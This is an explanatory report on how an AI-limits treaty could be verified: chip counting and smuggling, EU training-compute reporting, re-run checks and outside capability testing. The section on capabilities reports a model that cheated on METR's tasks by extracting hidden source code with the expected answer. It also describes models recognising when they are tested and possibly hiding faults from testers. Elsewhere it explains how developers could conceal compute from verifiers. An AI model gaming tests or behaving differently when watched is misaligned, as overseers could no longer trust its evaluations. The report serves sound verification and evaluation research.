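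- the electricity that data centres draw and the heat they give off
- sales and shipments of AI chips, as recorded by the companies that make and buy them
- the behaviour of models that outsiders can use and test
- reports from victims, such as a company whose computers an AI agent has broken into

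## Can AI chips and data centres be counted?

Even without a treaty, chip sales and electricity use already give outsiders a rough idea of how many AI chips exist and where many of them are. Chips suit this kind of estimate because a chip that left the factory last year still exists unless someone has scrapped it. But a rough idea may not be enough for governments that distrust each other, and chips are easy to lose track of once their maker has sold them.

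### From the factory to the data centre

TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of Nvidia's AI chips and knows how many it has produced. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers the hardware to its immediate customer. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, this customer may be a server assembler rather than the company that will run the servers. The assembler builds the chips into servers, often eight to a machine, and sells the servers to a cloud company or a distributor. If the servers cross a border, customs officials record their type and value, but usually not every chip's serial number.

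The owner of the data centre then enters the servers in its books and may rent them to someone else. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent almost all the chips they use. Each company or customs office records its own step, but no public register follows a chip from one step to the next. If a distributor resells a server, Nvidia may not know where it went.

Monitors who had all these records could draw up a balance like the one for plutonium:

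chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips declared − chips scrapped

The result would be only as accurate as the figure for chips made. Manufacturers could supply an exact figure, but outsiders have to estimate it.

### How many there are, and where

Epoch AI estimates sales mainly from companies' reported revenue and average prices. If a company earns $10 billion from a chip that costs about $30,000, it has sold roughly 330,000 of them, but if the average price was actually $25,000, it has sold 400,000. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI converts them into *H100-equivalents* (H100e), based on how many 8-bit calculations each can do per second. One Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100e.

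Companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips by the end of 2025, judging by Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of these were running, depending on whether installation takes six months or three. The total bought has probably more than doubled since then, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

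Most of the estimates for individual chips have a 90 per cent range from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central figure. In April 2026 the researchers also found that they had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. The error had added about a million H100e, or 5 per cent, to the world total, which is as much computing power as one of the world's largest data centres has.

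Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A separate analysis of customs records found that 72 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. An agreement between these two countries would therefore cover about four-fifths of the computing power sold since 2022.

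The table shows the five largest data centres at the end of November 2026, as estimated by Epoch AI, and a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia described in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Power means the electrical capacity available for computing.

| Site | Owner of the chips | Power (megawatts) | Computing power (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
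| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |
| Horinger | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 |

New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less computing capacity, so monitors who know only a site's power capacity still need to find out which chips it has. The figures also change quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts in early November and 300 megawatts higher at the end of the month.

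Satellite images are the main source for many of these estimates. An AI data centre produces so much heat that most of its cooling equipment has to stand outside or on the roof. Rows of diesel generators and an electrical substation also help to distinguish it from a warehouse. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the researchers identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and estimate from product specifications how much heat each can remove. Then they calculate

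power for computing = cooling per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

where the overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lighting. Dividing the result by the power that each chip and its share of the server need gives the number of chips.

The researchers estimated the cooling capacity of a Google building in Omaha from its seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans. Their result, 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly matched the figure in a permit document. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and arrived at 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. They now expect an estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, so a site they put at 140 megawatts would probably have between 100 and 196.

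Other analysts can check Epoch AI's calculations but may struggle to reproduce its analysis of satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that the published method does not explain in detail how to interpret the images.

The database covers 99 sites, which in early November had an estimated 45 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 per cent range from 30 to 78 per cent. More than half of the world's total may therefore be at sites the researchers have not yet catalogued, though few of the owners are likely to be hiding anything. The researchers find sites largely through company announcements, news reports and local permits, and a government that wanted to keep a data centre secret would try to prevent all of these.

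### What inspectors could establish

Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips at one site and lists each chip's serial number and position. Software can read all the serial numbers within minutes, but the company controls the software. So inspectors would also check some chips by hand, choosing them at random after receiving the list, much as New START's inspectors chose a missile.

If 1 per cent of the declared chips are absent, each check has a 99 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that *n* checks reveal at least one absent chip is

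1 − 0.99ⁿ

which reaches 95 per cent after 299 checks. If 5 per cent are absent, 59 checks are enough.

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the site. At a site with a million chips, 299 checks would still give a 95 per cent chance of detecting that 1 per cent were missing, but that 1 per cent would be 10,000 chips. Even at the smaller site, 1 per cent is 1,000 chips, and 1,000 H100s running at half their peak speed would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 23 days.

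The draft would let anyone keep sixteen chips unmonitored. Inspectors would have to check about 17,000 of the 100,000 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing that sixteen were missing.

Inspectors also couldn't save time by checking all the chips in a few racks. Some newer Nvidia racks contain 72 chips, so inspectors could make almost 299 checks in four racks. But if someone has removed 1 per cent of the racks, a random choice of four has only a 4 per cent chance of including a missing one.

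Once inspectors have counted the chips, they can install cameras at the exits, as Scher and Thiergart propose, and seal the racks. Technicians would still have to break some seals to replace failed chips. Inspectors would need a record of each replacement, and the company might have to keep the broken chips until someone had checked them.

All of this tests only the declared stock, so it would not reveal chips in a building the company never mentioned.

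### Chips that nobody declared

Smuggling gives some idea of how well outsiders can track chips that someone wants to hide. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates from both ends of the trade how many of these chips had reached China illegally by the end of 2025.

At the export end, they counted almost 300,000 H100e of chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or left legitimate channels. About half of that total came from one American indictment, which accuses Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Most of these allegations are unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China. But much smuggling is never discovered. The researchers assumed that about a quarter is, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything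 from 10 to 80 per cent.

The estimate from the Chinese end multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each was likely to handle. The two methods gave central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000 H100e. Combining them gave 660,000, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That central figure is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's.

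An earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS 2025). Epoch AI's estimate is broadly consistent with this, but that is weak confirmation because Epoch AI based part of its model on the earlier study.

One of the largest cases resembles a failed material balance. According to Bloomberg, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the other 50,000 went to China. In another case, a $120 million order was so large that Nvidia's staff had to inspect the installation, yet its 2,400 chips are on the list of alleged diversions. Continuous monitoring matters because an inspection shows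 only where the chips are that day.

Customs data can also reveal discrepancies. China recorded server imports of $3.8 billion from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exports to China of $0.6 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, although customs figures do not show what was inside each server. Selling the restricted chips is legal in China, so importers had little reason to hide them from Chinese customs. The comparison may work less well under a treaty in which China also agreed to limit its chips, because smugglers would then have a reason to deceive both customs offices.

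Running chips need electricity and cooling, which gives monitors another chance to find them. But Epoch AI finds it hard to spot data centres below about 100 megawatts. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing to electrical power, 100 megawatts would run the equivalent of almost 120,000 H100 chips. At half their peak speed, these could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than five hours.

Intelligence agencies can probably do better, since they have their own satellites and informants. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that monitors could detect 10,000 H100s, but the same computing power would need only about 8 megawatts on hardware as efficient as Colossus 2's. Many factories and ordinary data centres use that much, so monitors who relied on electricity records alone would have to investigate many innocent sites. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources as supplements to their six layers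 of evidence because these sources are less robust.

### Checking a chip's location from afar

Monitors could also use the chip itself to check its location. A trusted server would send it a random number, which the chip would sign with a secret key stored inside it and send back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the reply time sets an upper limit on the distance:

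maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × reply time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore receives a valid reply from a chip within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. Replies to servers in several places would narrow down the area. Scher and Thiergart consider the imprecision an advantage because a government could show roughly where its chips are without revealing the exact site or admitting inspectors. They suggest building the location check into new chips or adding a second processor beside existing ones.

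Its main weakness is the secret key. Anyone who extracted it could have another device reply from the expected place, so Scher and Thiergart think the chips would probably need better protection against tampering. A missing reply is also ambiguous, because the chip may have been smuggled, broken or switched off.

American politicians took up the idea of verifying chips' locations because of smuggling. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and members of both parties introduced a version in the House of Representatives. The bill would require location verification on export-controlled chips and make exporters tell the US government if they learn that a chip has been diverted. In December 2025 Nvidia described optional software that lets data-centre owners monitor their chips, and Reuters reported that the software could estimate a chip's location from the delay in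 communicating with Nvidia's servers. The software may help honest owners track their chips, but smugglers have no reason to install it.

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and in August it argued against building backdoors and "kill switches" into chips because hackers could exploit them. A location check doesn't have to include a way to switch the chip off, but many buyers would find it hard to confirm that it didn't. Trust would also be a difficulty for any treaty, since the Chinese government would have to trust a function designed by an American company, and the American government would have to trust one in Huawei's chips.

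### How chips differ from launchers

New START allowed each country 800 launchers and bombers, whereas there are many millions of AI chips. The number is less of a problem than it seems, because inspectors can check a sample as long as owners declare their chips. Their size is a bigger problem. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, which stays in place, but a server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms and fits in a van.

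Governments keep launchers for decades, while AI chips generally last several years, though the exact figure is disputed. This shorter life could help a new register, because unregistered chips would go out of use sooner. Sales have also grown so fast that chips shipped in the last two years account for most of the world's AI computing power. If manufacturers registered every new chip from today, the register would cover most of that power within about two years, even if monitors never found the older chips. This holds only while sales keep growing, so if a treaty sharply cut production, the unregistered chips would remain important for longer.

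Launchers also have no civilian users, apart from the occasional rocket converted to civilian use. AI chips belong mostly to companies, whose customers may be hospitals or banks with confidential data. An inspector doesn't need to see that data to read serial numbers, but the chips' owner may worry about what else the inspector could learn in the building.

A register of the newest AI chips would also leave out older and consumer chips, which can still train models. Monitors could define an "AI chip" by its performance, as American export controls do, but then someone could build a large cluster from chips just below that threshold.

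Defenders of counting reply that weaker chips are a poor substitute. An Nvidia RTX 4090, a powerful gaming card, has about a sixth of an H100's speed in the 16-bit calculations common in training. Matching the nominal speed of 10,000 H100s would take about 60,000 cards. The cards alone would draw up to 27 megawatts, nearly four times as much as the H100 chips, and they lack the fast connections that chips need to train a large model together. Buying and powering so many cards would be hard to keep secret.

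The reply is less convincing for older data-centre chips. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, has about a third of an H100's speed and does have fast connections, so a register should include it. Ignoring gaming cards permanently would also be risky, because researchers are finding ways to train models over slower connections.

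## Can anyone establish how much training the chips did?

An inspector who has counted every chip in a data centre doesn't know how much training the chips did. Usually only the company that trained the model knows, and governments that ask for the figure rely on the company's calculation. Companies therefore report training compute much as countries report emissions. The company multiplies an amount of activity by a factor and sends the result to a regulator.

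### What developers must tell Brussels

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Under the AI Act, the company that puts a general-purpose model on the market must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) call for the company to estimate the total training compute before the main training run starts, since it has to reserve the chips by then anyway. If the estimate is below the threshold, the company must keep tracking the total in case later training pushes the model over.

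The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and explains how the company arrived at it. The company may use any method that it believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. The guidelines describe two. The *hardware-based* method starts from the chips:

training compute = chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

Suppose a company runs 5,000 H100s for 60 days (5.184 million seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation. The guidelines put an H100's peak speed at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the total is

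5,000 × 5.184 × 10⁶ × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is just over the threshold.

The *architecture-based* method ignores the chips and starts from the model. It needs the number of *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the number of *tokens*, the words or parts of words in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to produce an output and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For many language models, therefore,

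training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 170 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost the same as the hardware estimate above.

A regulator can compare the two results, much as a climate reviewer compares the fuel a country supplied with the fuel its users burned. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, found that the two methods usually agree but can differ by a factor of two when some inputs are guesses. The study would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation, but it acknowledges that the comparison can't expose a company that has falsified the inputs to both methods so that the results agree.

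### Better chip counts barely help

With a margin of 30 per cent, the true figure for the 5,000-chip run could be from 0.72 to 1.33 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which could be above or below the threshold. A company that honestly estimates 0.99 × 10²⁵ doesn't have to notify anyone, even though the true figure could be almost 1.3 × 10²⁵.

Most of the uncertainty comes from utilisation. Suppose an outsider knows the number of chips to within 1 per cent, the running time to within 2 per cent and the utilisation to within 20 per cent, so that it could be anything from 32 to 48 per cent. The errors combine in the same way as in a greenhouse-gas inventory:

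√(1² + 2² + 20²) ≈ 20 per cent

If inspectors count every chip perfectly, the total is still uncertain by 20 per cent. If they instead obtain performance records that narrow the uncertainty in utilisation to 5 per cent, the total is uncertain by only 5.5 per cent.

An outsider without such records would have a margin of error much larger than 20 per cent. Utilisation in language-model training is typically between 20 and 60 per cent, according to Erben and colleagues. Someone who knew only the chips and the dates could therefore only estimate that the example run used between 5.1 × 10²⁴ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Computing time is expensive, so the company keeps careful accounts of it and can be far more precise.

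Chips also run faster when they calculate with less precise numbers. An H100's peak speed is about twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts operations the same at any precision. If the 5,000 chips had used 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, the total would have been 2.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and an inspector could not have detected the difference by counting chips.

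### What belongs in the total

Even with perfect records, companies and regulators would have to agree on which operations count as training. The European Commission wants providers to include all computation that contributed to a model's capabilities, with exceptions, but some of its choices are disputed.

*Synthetic data* is training material generated by another model. If it isn't publicly accessible, the provider must count the computation used to generate it, including for samples the provider discarded. A company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computation for all 100. Erben and colleagues would rather leave synthetic data out of the count, because a company can reuse it for many models and an auditor can't easily tell which model generated it. But they acknowledge that the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the things to count.

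A company may leave exploratory research and failed runs out of its training total if the only benefit was what its staff learned from them. Erben and colleagues agree with this exclusion because the discarded work never changed the final model's parameters. But it creates a problem for monitors, who can't tell a failed run from a successful one by looking at chip activity or electricity use.

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks, and a program adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The computation for this counts toward the threshold because it changes the parameters, but the computation used to train a separate model that grades the attempts doesn't. Including reinforcement learning can determine whether a company has to notify. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold.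 If the model then writes 10 trillion tokens of attempts, at two operations per parameter for each token, that adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵, above the threshold even before counting the computation used to adjust the parameters.

*Distillation* means training a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate a larger one. The new model's provider doesn't have to count the computation used to train the larger model, so a small model can gain abilities from a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP while its own total stays under 10²⁵. In June 2025, New York's legislature tried to close this gap by passing a bill that also covered expensive models distilled from larger ones.

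The largest disagreement concerns combined models. If a company joins ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission's rule counts the training of all ten, for a total of 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest model, which gives 10²⁵. They concede that a company could exploit this to hide computation but say they had seen no evidence of anyone doing so.

A company that modifies a model someone else trained counts as the provider of the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. If the original model was trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the company could use almost 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it without counting as the provider.

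These exceptions make the total harder to check. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware-based method to regulators because it is simple and reveals less about how a company trains its models. But chip records show only how much work the chips did, not what it was for, so for each exception the regulator has to rely on the company's explanation of which hours to leave out.

### What the Commission can do with the figure

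Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission has much more power than the reviewers under the Paris Agreement have. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

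The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models already in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. Mondaq doesn't list training compute among the topics, so there is no public sign yet that the office has tested a company's FLOP figure.

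If a company's answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself. Erben and colleagues point out that larger training runs tend to produce better test results, so a regulator could roughly estimate training compute from a model's scores. This might expose a company that declared a small fraction of the compute it used. The method would work poorly for distilled models, which score better than their own training compute would suggest.

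The number of declarations to check is also growing. Bertuzzi (2026) noted in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the threshold dates from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission had made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for 2026, but Bertuzzi found that it hadn't committed to a change. Erben and colleagues' earlier forecasts of how many models would be above the threshold, for dates up to August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007.

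### American thresholds

American laws set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. The 5,000 chips in the example would have to run for more than a year and a half to reach it.

Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 used this figure for training runs. It also covered computing clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, equal to about 100,000 H100s. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule under which companies would have reported every three months on plans to train such models or acquire such clusters. The government could then have compared the stock of chips that companies declared with the training they declared. But Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule, which never took effect.

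States have since adopted the threshold without requiring developers to report how much computation they used. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The threshold determines which developers have to publish safety information and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold. In practice, each developer works out for itself whether it is covered.

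### Asking the cloud companies

Many developers rent their chips, and the company that owns the chips keeps its own records of how many each customer used and for how long, so that it can bill them. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could compare these records with the developer's declaration. If a customer had 20,000 chips on a fast network for three months, it probably carried out a large training run. Regulators could also require cloud companies to identify their biggest customers, as banks must do to prevent money laundering, which might reveal developers that never notified anyone.

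Cloud records give only an upper limit, since the customer may have spent part of the time on failed runs or answering users' questions. A developer could also split its work between several cloud companies. The method is weakest when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, as at Google. The EU would also need help from other governments, because about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe.

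### Re-running part of the work

A government would put little trust in bills from a rival's domestic cloud company. A stronger test is to repeat some of the declared training and see whether the results match.

The method works because training proceeds in small steps, each of which depends on the one before. The developer regularly saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of all the model's parameters at that moment, and logs the data and software used between checkpoints. For every entry, the developer sends the verifier a *hash*, a short code calculated from a file's contents. The hash reveals nothing useful about those contents, but if the developer later hands over an altered file, its hash will not match the one the verifier holds.

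Later the verifier chooses some intervals at random. Computers that both sides trust load the checkpoint from the start of each chosen interval, repeat the declared steps and compare the outcome with the next checkpoint. If the chips spent that time training a different model, the outcome won't match. The developer can't change the log after learning which intervals the verifier chose, because the changed file would no longer match its hash.

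Suppose the developer logs its 60-day run in 1,440 hourly entries, and 5 per cent of them are false. As with missing chips, 59 random checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. The verifier has to repeat only 4 per cent of the training, which would take a trusted centre with 500 chips about 25 days. But the false entries could conceal 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. If only 1 per cent of the entries were false, the verifier would have to repeat about a fifth of the run to have the same chance of finding one.

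A developer could also cheat without making any false entries about the training itself. If the 5,000 chips achieved 50 per cent utilisation and the developer declared 40, it could finish the declared training in 48 days' worth of chip time and use the other 12 for something else. In that time the chips could perform 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of secret training, more than twice the draft treaty's limit, and every interval the verifier repeated would still match. A false utilisation figure can therefore hide work, and utilisation is also the largest source of honest error. To detect this kind of cheating, verifiers would have to know how fast the declared work could have run on those chips. Baker and colleagues list this among the problems researchers still have to solve.

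### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six verification layers, one of which includes re-running. Each layer, once fully developed, should be enough to verify compliance by itself. The table summarises them.

| Layer | What verifiers would get | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Records of each chip's work, made by the chip | The other side may not trust the chip's supplier, and older chips may need replacing |
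| Network taps | A copy of the data that passes between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power readings to compare with the declared work, plus re-runs | Probably needs separate, trusted computers |
| Whistle-blower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Some people lie well |
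| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the other side's consent | Third parties can't easily confirm it |

The first layer would give the clearest view. *Secure boot* lets a chip start only with approved software. *Confidential computing* protects data while the chip works on it and can certify which software is running. Together they could produce a log that the chip's owner can't alter.

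The second and third layers suit chips that companies have already installed. Training on thousands of chips requires them to exchange data constantly, so a device on the cables could record traffic that doesn't fit the declared work. Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as electrical power. They can't identify a model, but they can help to find work missing from the log by detecting that the chips were busy during hours the log lists as idle. Re-runs can't do this because they only test whether the log's entries are true.

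*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft posted online for criticism, describes how network taps could work. Simple devices on the cables would calculate hashes of the traffic and send only those to the verifier, so the data would stay at the site. When the verifier picks a random sample, the owner would have to feed the original data into a sealed system, which reports only an answer in a form both sides agreed on beforehand. The whole verification system should use existing parts and cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors. It would also need guards and cameras to prevent anyone from rewiring the taps.

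The draft argues that verifying total FLOP, or the split between training and other uses, wouldn't be enough for many agreements. For example, if a treaty banned certain uses of an approved model, a correct total would help little in checking compliance. The taps would therefore record enough to identify each piece of work the chips did. This would make the system useful for many kinds of rules but also more intrusive.

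A mismatch would not prove cheating either, because it could come from a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit in a chip's memory. The agreement may collapse if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, but if the verifier readily accepts excuses, a cheat can always blame a malfunction. The draft calls for tests to find out which false alarms are common, and for an agreed procedure to investigate the others.

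### What exists so far

The layers that rely on people are the closest to being ready for use. The Commission has launched a whistle-blower tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. An employee who knows that a FLOP figure is false can therefore already report it. But the tool is meant to help a regulator oversee companies, and an employee who exposed a secret government project would take a much greater risk. Interviews and intelligence work have long been used in arms control, but they depend on the skill of the people involved and can't quantify training compute.

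Parts of the technical layers exist too. Nvidia sells AI chips with confidential computing, which customers use to protect their data from the company that runs the servers. A treaty would need the feature to withstand tampering by the data centre's owner, who can open the server. In October 2025 American academic and industry researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted secret keys that recent processors use to certify which software is running. They showed that the attack could also undermine the certificates for Nvidia's chips.

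Researchers have tested re-running on a small scale. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a version called *proof-of-learning* in 2021 and tried it on image-recognition models. Other researchers soon forged training records that passed the check, using less computation than real training requires. Baker and colleagues still list detecting such forgeries as an open problem.

Re-running also requires the same calculation to give the same result twice, which AI chips don't guarantee. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, gave a language model the same prompt 1,000 times with deliberate randomness switched off and got 80 different answers. After its engineers rewrote some of the underlying operations, all 1,000 answers were identical, although the model ran more slowly. This test used a finished model on a few chips. A training run on thousands of chips, some of which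 fail along the way, is harder to reproduce exactly. Verifiers would probably have to accept small differences, and a cheat could try to hide within them.

The complete systems are still only designs, and the one in the network-tap draft isn't yet ready for the laboratory. For now, a regulator that wants to know how much training the chips did can ask the developer, compare the developer's two estimates and perhaps look at the cloud company's bills.

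## Can a model's capabilities be measured by someone other than its developer?

To find out what a model can do, testers have to give it a set of tasks, see which ones it completes, and infer how it would do on others. The score therefore depends partly on the tools, time and instructions they provide. A regulator or inspector could not determine the finished model's capabilities from its parameters, or even from an exact FLOP figure.

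### One model, three results

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, summarises their abilities with a measure called the *time horizon*. It times skilled people on software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the successes and failures. In simplified form the curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

where *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how quickly the model's success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so the horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time. With a horizon of eight hours and *b* equal to 1, a model would complete 80 per cent of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 32-hour ones.

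In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found that the model cheated more than any public model METR had run on the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95 per cent range (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
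| Discard those attempts | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count it as success | Over 270 | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The range in the second row is wide because METR had no data left for several of the longest tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings. METR found in 2025 that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and they have since grown faster. Even at one doubling every four months, the choice of scoring rule changes the estimate as much as a year and a half of progress would.

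The European Commission's 30 per cent margin for training compute gives a range whose top is less than twice its bottom, compared with eight times for time horizons under METR's standard method alone. The comparison is rough because hours and FLOP are different scales, but a treaty limit on time horizons would need a very wide safety margin.

The test software can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same OpenAI model in September 2026, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. The two runs used different *harnesses*, the programs that pass each puzzle to the model and carry out its moves. The standard harness, which produced the lower score, lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses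 long histories. The run with the higher score also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the second harness with its reasoning effort set to "none".

The standard harness score gives a fair comparison between models from different companies, while the other score is closer to what a skilled user could get out of Astra, which matters more to someone worried about misuse. The two scores are easy to mix up. TNW admits that its coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. OpenAI had already explained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) how much better Sol did with similar features switched on.

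A success shows that a model can do something, but a failure may only mean that the testers chose the wrong set-up. Testers can therefore show that a model exceeds a capability limit much more easily than they can show that it stays below one. Inspectors who look for undeclared missiles and find none have the same difficulty, because they may have missed some.

Outsiders who test without the developer's help will probably miss some of the best settings and underestimate the model's capabilities. The developer knows the settings but has a stake in the result, much like the owners of Greene's cattle. It wants a high score when it is selling the model and a low one when a high score would bring restrictions.

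Sometimes a rough answer is enough. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, although METR had no reliable estimate of the model's time horizon. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, but OpenAI had supplied those scores.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a missile, which has the same number of warheads whether or not an inspector is looking, a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Researchers have shown that models often can. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the human comparison group reached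 92.

Those models had been asked to look for tests. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, without being asked, remarked on being tested in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. This counts only written remarks, so the true rate of recognition could be higher. Both figures are more than a year old and describe models that companies have since replaced. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but gave no rate.

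A model's recognition that it is being tested matters most in tests of how it tends to behave, such as whether it deceives its users. It could also distort tests of ability if the model held back on purpose. Testers can respond by making their tasks more realistic or by reading the model's *chain of thought*, the working it writes out before it answers. But METR warns that a future model with fewer visible faults could be harder to judge, because it may have become safer or may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks testers could not tell which from an ordinary pre-release test and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

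### Compute as a stand-in for capability

Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for capability. It is a reasonable guide among models of the same age, since models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. It becomes less reliable over time as developers learn to use compute more efficiently.

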